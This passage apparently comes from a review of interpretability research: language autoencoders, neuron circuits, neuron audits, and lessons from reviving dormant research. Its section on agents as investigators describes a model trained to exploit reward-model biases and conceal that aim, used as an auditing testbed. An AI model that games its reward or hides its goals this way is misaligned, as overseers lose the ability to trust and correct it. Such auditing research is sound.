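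Lindsey takes a position in between, finding tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. One project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found that the first principal component of the model's activity seemed to represent the character. They then tried using this component to make the model harder to manipulate, a task they would probably have struggled to invent at the start. Principal component analysis was useful in this project even though SAEs had largely displaced it.

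### Descriptions in words

Most of these methods produce a direction or a list of features that researchers still have to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to get a description in English instead.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives one activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, R, receives only this text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces

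‖h − R(V(h))‖²

An SAE encodes an activation vector as a list of feature activations, while an NLA encodes it as text. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, and without preparation the first copy produced nonsense. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model might be thinking at the end of each, then trained both copies on these descriptions. This preparation gave the NLA its style, and probably some of its assumptions about what models think.

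NLAs often make things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers found three signs that help to separate true claims from false ones:

- Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details.
- Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.
- Removing a true claim usually makes the reconstruction worse than removing a false one does, though this is too noisy to settle individual cases.

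Training made the descriptions more informative on tests with known answers but barely changed the rate of false claims. As with SAEs, better reconstruction did not guarantee more trustworthy results.

These signs come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but claims about what the model was thinking need other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the NLA's output suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another case, a calculator returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported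 this.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the rabbit poem that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. A second test is more convincing, because adding anything related to "mouse" might have made that word more likely in the first. In the second test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, though the edit mentioned no particular number. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

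Users of an NLA don't have to interpret top examples, but they have to be more sceptical, because a fluent paragraph is more persuasive than a list of text fragments. NLAs also need a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and each description is about 500 tokens long, so researchers can't describe every token in a long conversation.

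### Agents as investigators

AI agents can read these descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

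Human researchers had tried to discover the hidden aim in the original exercise. This time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, examined its activations, tested hypotheses and wrote a report. Agents with an NLA could find the hidden aim without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs helped agents work out what the model's odd behaviours had in common, but did not significantly increase the number of these behaviours that agents found.

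The researchers built the NLA from the altered model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The NLA's descriptions may therefore have come partly from what it learned in that training, not only from the activation it was describing. That doesn't matter to an investigator who only wants to find the model's aim, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the activations contained.

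The agents' judgment was sometimes poor. Those that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented documents almost at once. Agents that could also search later training data did worse, because they wrongly assumed the problem had started there and mostly searched there.

People still made several choices that affected the result. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. They also rewrote the grading rules, because the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, and checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change may well have been fair, but it favoured the kind of tool they were testing.

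Agents can now do much of the searching, questioning and reading, and researchers have begun using them to reread neurons. Google DeepMind considers it one of the field's successes that some investigations are routine enough to hand to agents. In the hidden-aim test, however, the researchers knew the answer, so they could tell which agents had succeeded. When agents investigate an unfamiliar model, someone has to judge whether a convincing report is correct.

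## 2026: the return to neurons and to reading weights

The practical tests of 2025 compared sparse dictionaries with probes, prompts and word counts, but seldom with the model's own neurons. Most researchers believed that neurons mixed too many meanings to be worth testing. The work on attribution graphs had compared its transcoders with neurons selected by how active they were, but Arora and colleagues point out that it had not run its gradient-based tracing on neurons. When they ran similar tracing on neurons in 2026, the neurons did about as well as dictionary features.

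### Before the down-projection

An MLP block multiplies its neuron activations, h, by a matrix of output weights called the down-projection to get m, the vector it adds to the residual stream:

m = W_down h

Earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionary features had used the coordinates of m as the "neurons", although only h has a privileged basis. Suppose a block has one active neuron, with activation 2 and output weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). This neuron is a single non-zero number in h but becomes (1, −1, 1, −1) in m, so an analyst working in m needs four units to keep the effect of one neuron. In a real model, m has thousands of coordinates.

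To see how much this mattered, Arora and colleagues used the subject-verb agreement sentences that Marks and colleagues had used for feature circuits. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and took 300 pairs of sentences per task to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. If L is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, the score for a set of units is

(L with only those units intact − L with none intact) / (L of the full model − L with none intact)

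where the researchers replace every other unit with its average. The circuit should score close to 1, and everything outside the circuit close to 0. For instance, if L is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit averaged, a circuit that gives 3.8 by itself and leaves 0.2 when removed scores 0.95 and 0.05.

Using h instead of m made the circuits about 100 times smaller, nearly as small as circuits built from SAE features. A better attribution method eliminated the remaining difference in size.

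### A method from image classifiers

Arora and colleagues first estimated each unit's importance with integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had, averaging gradients at ten points between two inputs. This took ten backward passes, and others had found the method noisy in deep models. RelP, the method used in the cabinet study, takes one backward pass.

RelP descends from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to show which pixels had led an image classifier to its decision. That method starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The scores in each layer should add up to the output score.

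For a sentence x and its partner x′ with the opposite number, the RelP score of a neuron with activation v is

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂L*/∂v

Here L* is the logit difference in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on x but treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. The copy holds the attention weights constant, as researchers had done since 2021, along with the factor that rescales the residual stream.

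Llama's neurons need one more rule. Each multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u:

v = g σ(g) u

where σ is a function between 0 and 1. If g is 2 and u is 3, then σ(g) is 0.88 and v is 5.28. With σ(g) held fixed, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.28 for g and another 5.28 for u, which adds up to twice the neuron's activation. Relevance propagation has a "half rule" for this situation. It halves the gradient wherever two values multiply, so g and u get 2.64 each and the total is right again.

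With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on the agreement sentences. RelP also did best among attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The researchers used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so errors in the approximation could not make a bad circuit look good. Arora and colleagues took the name RelP from Jafari and colleagues, who had developed the same method at about the same time.

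They also tried finding circuits without the partner sentences, by replacing v(x′) with zero. Neuron circuits were again considerably smaller than the alternatives. This method could help with behaviour for which nobody can write neat sentence pairs, but the tests still compared a right verb with a wrong one, so someone had to define the behaviour first.

### From Dallas to Austin with neurons

The formula for v also explains why researchers in 2026 often counted "neuron poles" instead of neurons. Since u can be negative, a neuron in a model like Llama can have strong negative activations, which push the residual stream the opposite way. Quite different text may trigger the positive and negative activations, so researchers read and label them separately.

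Arora and colleagues used poles to repeat the study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of this kind. For the Dallas question, they used RelP to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five likeliest next tokens. Each neuron already had a description, chosen as the best of 20 written by a language model. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups of the earlier study, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

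The researchers knew the six groups in advance and had 257 neurons to choose from, so it isn't very surprising that they found neurons for each group. Steering was a better test. When they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way its label implied. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states.

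The most convincing result came from one pole of a neuron in layer 23, described as the word "is" in text about state capitals. Varying the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The experiment used the same neuron and range for every question, which left much less room to select a flattering case.

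### Few neurons but many connections

Even a circuit of 200 neurons can be hard to read because of the connections between its neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for the score to stay above 80%. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their later software addresses this by grouping neurons and summarising the circuit, so people read less of it directly.

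Researchers can also train a model to have fewer connections. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each simple task they chose, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit researchers found, an early neuron activates on any quotation mark, and another neuron distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the string. A person can follow each step in the weights. This takes much the same skill that researchers practised on attention-only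 models in 2021, except that the models here also include MLP blocks.

Anthropic's SoLU researchers had also changed a model to make it easier to read, but they changed its activations rather than its weights, and features could survive as small values that the next step made large again. No later step can enlarge a weight of exactly zero. But sparser weights make a model less capable for its size. Larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and present-day commercial models are far larger. Early attempts to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones were promising but preliminary.

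### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that ordinary networks never had the problem these methods were trying to solve. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view in 2020 and, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, had later left interpretability "pessimistic" about its progress.

The best-known evidence for the old view was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of the neuron as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Since nothing seemed to link cats to cars, the neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity.

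Cammarata's new label was "V shape". A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both come to a point. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite the neuron, and that round shapes suppress it. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. These extra cases are more persuasive than the cats and cars, because anyone could have invented a label to fit pictures they had already seen.

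It isn't obvious how the V label covers the cat legs in the 2020 description. If the neuron responded only to the V, it should also respond about equally to any V of the right size and angle, whatever the object. A 30 October revision to the essay, which HeadTopics describes, clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars and that the V is what they have in common. A sceptic could accept this more modest claim and still call the neuron polysemantic. Testing the neuron on drawings of Vs at many angles, like the drawn curves of 2020, would show how much of the response comes from the shape alone.

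Cammarata also reinterpreted a circuit the researchers had shown in 2020, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons in the next layer. They took this as a case of superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. That explanation only makes sense if later neurons use the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If some of the "dog" neurons are of this kind, the shared pose could explain why a car detector feeds them. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one, so a belief that shaped years of research had rested partly on a single example.

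The essay also reports experiments on image models. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata made standard improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The two judgments came years apart, and Cammarata had become better at interpreting neurons in the meantime, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the better architecture.

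Varying the size of the network gives a clearer test. If networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons when they run short of them, neurons in smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata compared networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones were only less specific. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. Dictionary features also split into more specific ones as dictionaries grow.

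### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these cases by recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds offshoots to what it already detects during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then added "diy", and then added "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would have trouble explaining why it responds to both the letters and the phrase.

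The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper on image models by Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and others. At that time, Cammarata had not watched neurons develop during training. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training make this possible, and they can also be used to test the idea. If it is right, the offshoots should appear one after another, and each should resemble something already there.

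Without such a test, recursive generalization could explain too much, because a person can connect almost any two topics given enough intermediate steps. A link that anyone can check is better evidence. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. According to the account thezvi quotes, Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also pointed to "pr". In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had made sense of a puzzling dictionary feature the same way, by decoding the string that activated it.

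Cammarata's simple exercise for neurons like this is to describe what one responds to without listing groups of nouns. "Cats and cars" breaks this rule, and trying to replace it may lead to "V shape". Beginners could learn the exercise quickly, but it also encourages them to look for a single theme whether or not there is one.

### What the neuron audits counted

Cammarata also estimated how many neurons have one main meaning. These estimates measure something different from the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI's 2023 labelling project had explained well, though news reports often cite the figures together.

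| Audit | What it counted | What it took to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A model could predict the activations from GPT-4's explanation, with a score above 0.7 | About 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

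Both audits examined GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports the newer one. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance alone would rarely move the estimate by more than about four percentage points. But a neuron with one clear meaning could still fail the 2023 test. Finding out how much of the difference between the results comes from better explanations would require scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons with the 2023 test.

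The comparison with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, also changes the network and the unit. Splitting a neuron into two poles makes a single meaning easier to find, because a neuron with a different meaning at each end counts as two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron. GPT-2 XL's activation function shrinks negative values to almost zero, so its neurons have only one strong pole. thezvi, who thinks highly of the essay, also warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison.

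Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says the result depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". Another 7% or so of poles had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. One pole responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Some of its activations had looked unrelated because the software considered only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Cammarata had learned from the curve detectors how much weak activations matter, but chose here to give more weight to strong ones, arguing that the network's own range of activation should determine the weighting.

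### Objections to the essay, and a companion study

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata had partly anticipated this by arguing that the exact percentage matters much less than why things share a neuron. This is a fair point about how networks learn, but someone who wants to use a neuron to detect dangerous behaviour needs to know everything that activates it.

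Nanda also worried that a neuron for pointed objects might look harmless but could mean something quite different when it fires together with another neuron. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them one by one. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain each other as researchers understand more of a network, which makes a neuron's hidden second use harder to miss. That may be right, but researchers can't confirm it by examining neurons separately.

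A companion study from Goodfire addressed some of these concerns in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. So people who focus on strong activations miss little of what affects the average prediction, though weak activations could still matter a lot on a few rare inputs.

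To make "one meaning" less a matter of taste, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by their causes and effects. Two kinds of text belong to the same "mode" if they excite the neuron through similar earlier neurons and similar later neurons respond, even if the topics look different to a person. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. One neuron mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The method uses circuits, as Nanda had called for, and leaves less to the reader's judgment, although someone still has to decide how similar two sets of causes must be. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

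They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used them to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Where activations were strong, simulated values based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- A model used them to write new text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

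Random text is a much easier contrast than passages on a closely related subject. Simulating the activations is harder, because the description has to reproduce values the model can use. The third test resembles the feature visualisation of 2017, except that the description comes first and can fail. Text from this test is less useful for showing what a neuron does on ordinary inputs, as the doughnut experiments had shown for images.

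The results may also depend on the texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argued that a good explanation should help with unfamiliar behaviour, and proposed testing neurons on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about top examples in 2021. The point applies as much to agents as to people, since an agent that has seen only ordinary text can write a confident but incomplete description.

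### Reading what a neuron adds

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, avoided some of this dependence on examples by starting from a neuron's output. A neuron may fire on thousands of different passages, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they asked what that vector means.

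One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which promotes "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic to anyone who reads only its inputs. An automatic description of those inputs did not mention "John".

In 2021 researchers had found the words a neuron promotes by multiplying its output vector w by the final matrix W_U, which misses whatever later layers do with the vector. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, one nudges the residual stream at a given layer, records how the final layer moves, and averages this over many texts. The result is a matrix J for that layer, and the word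 scores become

W_U J w

Suppose w is (1, 0) and the final matrix takes the score for "John" from the second number. The 2021 method gives "John" a score of 0. But if later layers usually add twice the first number to the second, Jw is (1, 2) and "John" scores 2. Using Jw can still give wrong results when later layers respond differently in different contexts, because opposite effects may cancel in the average. Researchers who multiplied weights through InceptionV1's narrow layers had the same problem with a neuron that responded to fine detail.

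Shone and Dunlap used this technique to test three common objections to neurons, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. On the objection that neurons mix concepts, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that added one concept in one context and something else in another would not count towards this 1%. The result is about what neurons do to the output, so it doesn't refute the older observation that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

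Another objection was that each layer might represent a concept in its own way. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it much easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model. The third objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but they found that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be read, although this takes more work than finding a single "fact neuron" would.

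A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by their top examples, automatic descriptions and J-lens words. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Neurons also come with the model, so a researcher doesn't need labels or a dictionary to start.

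They also compared neurons before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only questioned the model might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### Who went back to neurons

| Return | Older skill | What was new | Who did it |
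|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of neurons, Arora and colleagues | Contrasting sentences, frozen attention and relevance propagation | Applying them to activations before the down-projection | Researchers who had worked on patching and steering |
| Weight-sparse transformers, OpenAI | Reading weights by hand | Training most weights to be zero | A team led by Gao, who had earlier led the search for features in GPT-4 |
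| Rereading neurons, Cammarata | Finding what top examples share | Following neurons through training and using AI tools | An original practitioner |
| Neuron descriptions, Tigges and colleagues | Labelling, ablation and making inputs that excite a neuron | Agents that write descriptions, and modes based on circuits | Cammarata and Goodfire colleagues, including McGrath of the Hydra study |
| Output vectors, Shone and Dunlap | Finding the words that a neuron's weights promote | The J-lens and moving outputs between layers | Two researchers outside the 2020 circuits team, one of them on a fellowship |

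Arora and colleagues had already shown that neuron circuits could work months before the essay appeared, so the newcomers were not simply following Cammarata's lead. Cammarata had learned to read neurons by spending thousands of hours with one network. Arora's team and the Anthropic researchers didn't have to, because software had already described every neuron in Llama. They still needed to know when to distrust those descriptions. Anyone who took them at face value could easily have missed the neuron for "John".

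## What restarting a dormant interpretability programme would take

The researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 had an unusually easy restart. The field had neglected single neurons for only a few years, the networks were still public, and many of the people who had first studied them still worked in AI. A dormant programme is a line of research that has lost its active practitioners but left papers, code or data behind, so newcomers may have nobody to ask. Sociologists of science have long studied, mostly in laboratories and weapons programmes, how much newcomers can repeat from documents alone.

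### Lasers, sapphire and bombs

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost about £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and later at five in North America. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded.

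The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or taken on someone who knew how to build one. Even then they often failed at first, because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One group passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not make the electrodes and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

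Collins gives a simpler example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how close it has to be. Someone with only the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead too long for the laser to work.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a measurement that took about 20 years to spread beyond Moscow. Q describes how long a material rings after being struck. A Russian team had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody in the West had exceeded about 50 million. In 1998 researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The Russian returned in June 1999, and after another week they obtained one.

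By then the Glasgow group had learned to hang the crystal from a much shorter thread, to use fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire, and to judge by eye how much grease the thread should leave on the crystal. Above all, they had learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, but their visitor would make tiny changes for days before believing it.

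The visits also gave them a reason to persevere. Between the two Glasgow visits, they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a Russian crystal and never got a high value. The Russians then checked their notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as they had said. A group that knew the Russians only from their papers might well have decided the claim was false. Collins therefore proposed that papers should report how hard an experiment was. He gives the invented example of a result that first took 165 runs over 17 months and now takes about seven runs per new sample.

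MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (later version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*), argued that if weapons design stopped and nobody learned from the last designers, restarting it would partly mean reinventing it. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from a spy who had helped design it, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original. Britain took five years, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. American designers said that a newcomer needs five years to become useful. One had tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

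This evidence is weaker than that from lasers. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce plutonium, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken. Some of the designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of experience. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, he and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

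Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a possible counterexample. An American weapons laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to work from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but nobody built it, so the experiment did not test the practical engineering that had delayed other countries.

### What the critics dispute

Collins defines tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not, put into words, formulas or diagrams. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer a "skeptical economist's guide" to the idea in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. A natural question for economists is when it is worth someone's while to write the knowledge down. Often it would have taken very little effort. For example, once the Glasgow group knew that the thread should be short, they could have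 told anyone else in one sentence.

*More on Tacit Knowledge* (2007) quotes a complaint that economists treat tacit knowledge as an established fact when it is a hypothesis that needs testing. The same caution applies when a laboratory fails to copy another's work, because it may lack money or have a bad crystal rather than lack a skill.

*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) argues on philosophical grounds that Collins's contrast between "tacit" and "explicit" confuses knowing how to do something with the physical process that makes it possible. For instance, a complete explanation of how a bicycle stays upright would not teach anyone to ride. The paper traces the confusion to a misreading of Wittgenstein on following rules. A team restarting old work doesn't have to settle this argument, but it needs to know which instructions would be enough for someone who had never met the original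 researchers.

### Easy to copy, hard to judge

Interpretability should be much easier to revive from documents than laser building. Researchers can copy a file of weights exactly, which they can't do with a crystal. Many experiments on a single neuron take minutes, so a newcomer could make 165 attempts in days instead of months. Published code also records choices that a written description might leave out, as the circuit diagram left out the position of the capacitor.

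Even so, some of the problems with sapphire have close parallels in interpretability. The table uses four of Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge. The fifth, which covers abilities people use without knowing how, such as speaking a language, played no major part in the sapphire case.

| Kind of knowledge | In the sapphire work | A parallel in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed, on purpose or for lack of space | Exploratory runs need only a moderate vacuum | Which neurons researchers studied and gave up on |
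| Overlooked because the two sides attend to different things | The thread should be very short | Whether "neuron" means a value before or after the down-projection |
| Easier to show than to describe | How much grease is enough | How faint a curve still counts as a curve |
| Unrecognised even by the expert | Which properties of the thread matter | Small differences between two copies of InceptionV1, which Gorton found had changed its behaviour |

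A more serious difference is that interpretability often lacks a clear test of success. A laser either works or it doesn't, and MacKenzie notes that people have seldom disagreed about whether a nuclear test succeeded. Collins and Evans write in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that in less clear cases, tacit knowledge affects whether scientists agree that a replication has succeeded.

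Quick experiments help newcomers learn faster only if the results can prove them wrong. Some claims in interpretability have a good test. If a group of neurons represents Texas, for example, suppressing it should make the model name another state's capital instead of Austin. But a wrong description of a neuron produces no error message, and researchers accepted the "cat and car" label for years.

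### A founder and several newcomers

In the revivals of 2026, Cammarata, who had helped start the earlier work, reread material from it, while Arora's team and the Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap worked mainly from later methods and code.

A founder knows things that are missing from the papers. Someone reading about the car and dog circuit in 2020 could not tell whether the researchers had chosen it from fifty similar cases, but Cammarata knew that they had never found another. However, a founder's judgment is hard to check. Cammarata helped establish the original view and later rejected it, and few people know the network well enough to say which judgment was better.

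Newcomers have less to defend and may notice what experts take for granted. Arora and colleagues could see that earlier comparisons had used the wrong "neurons" without remembering the 2020 work, because the argument about privileged bases had been in print since 2021. Anyone can rerun the comparison they then made.

These newcomers don't show that documents are enough, however. Arora's team already had experience with patching and steering. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic, which also employed Olah, so they may have had the kind of personal contact that the laser builders needed. A proper test would require a group that had never spoken to anyone from the original project.

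If a founder is available, it is probably best for newcomers to do the work and the founder to spend a week or two with them. In the sapphire case, three one-week visits were enough. The founder could tell the newcomers which published results the team had never quite trusted and which problems had taken much longer than expected.

Newcomers also benefit from knowing that a task is possible. MacKenzie compares such newcomers to a child who has seen an older sibling learn to ride a bicycle and so doesn't give up after the first few falls. Anyone who starts studying neurons now can take encouragement from the successes of 2026. In a line of research that nobody has revived, a newcomer may take a few early failures as proof that it was a dead end.

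Relevance propagation, the 2015 method for image classifiers that RelP is based on, was never dormant. Research groups in Berlin, where much of the early work took place, kept developing it and adapted it to transformers while most people in mechanistic interpretability used patching. By the time researchers wanted it for language-model circuits, people who understood its rules had already tested them on newer architectures. A small group that keeps a method working may therefore be more useful than a large archive, though one case can't show how often that is true.

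These cases don't show how often revivals succeed, because people write papers about the ones that work. Five reported successes could mean a 100% success rate if no other team tried, or 10% if another 45 tried and gave up without publishing. The 2026 cases are also related, since Cammarata contributed to two of them, and they all involve work that had been out of favour for only a few years.

Collins avoided part of this problem by asking each laboratory which others were trying to build the laser, so he heard about failures too. Someone could similarly ask interpretability research groups which old results they had tried to reproduce and what had happened.

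### What remains of the image-model work

The most important material from the image-model period is still usable. The weights of InceptionV1 are public, and the Distill articles remain online with many of their interactive figures, although the journal stopped regular publication in 2021. After checking that a copy of the network behaves like the original, a reader can look up any neuron the articles mention.

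The software has aged more. Lucid depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, which Google replaced in 2019 with a partly incompatible version 2. Lucent, the library Gorton used, is an easier place to start. Newer code can fail too. One user reported that the demonstration notebooks in the code OpenAI released with its 2023 neuron descriptions did not work.

OpenAI Microscope was a website of ready-made feature visualisations, covering nine vision models at launch. OpenAI said that visualising networks systematically could take hundreds of hours of GPU time, and Analytics India Magazine quotes its aim of providing "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term study. Because a website lasts only as long as someone maintains it, a new team should save the pages it needs at the start, or generate pictures for a single layer if they are missing.

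Anthropic's internal tool Garcon let the company's researchers inspect and change activations inside large models. Anthropic described it in 2021 but did not release the code. Nanda had used it there, missed it after leaving, and modelled the open library TransformerLens on it. The design became public because someone who knew the tool well rebuilt it, much as a new laboratory got its laser through someone who had already built one.

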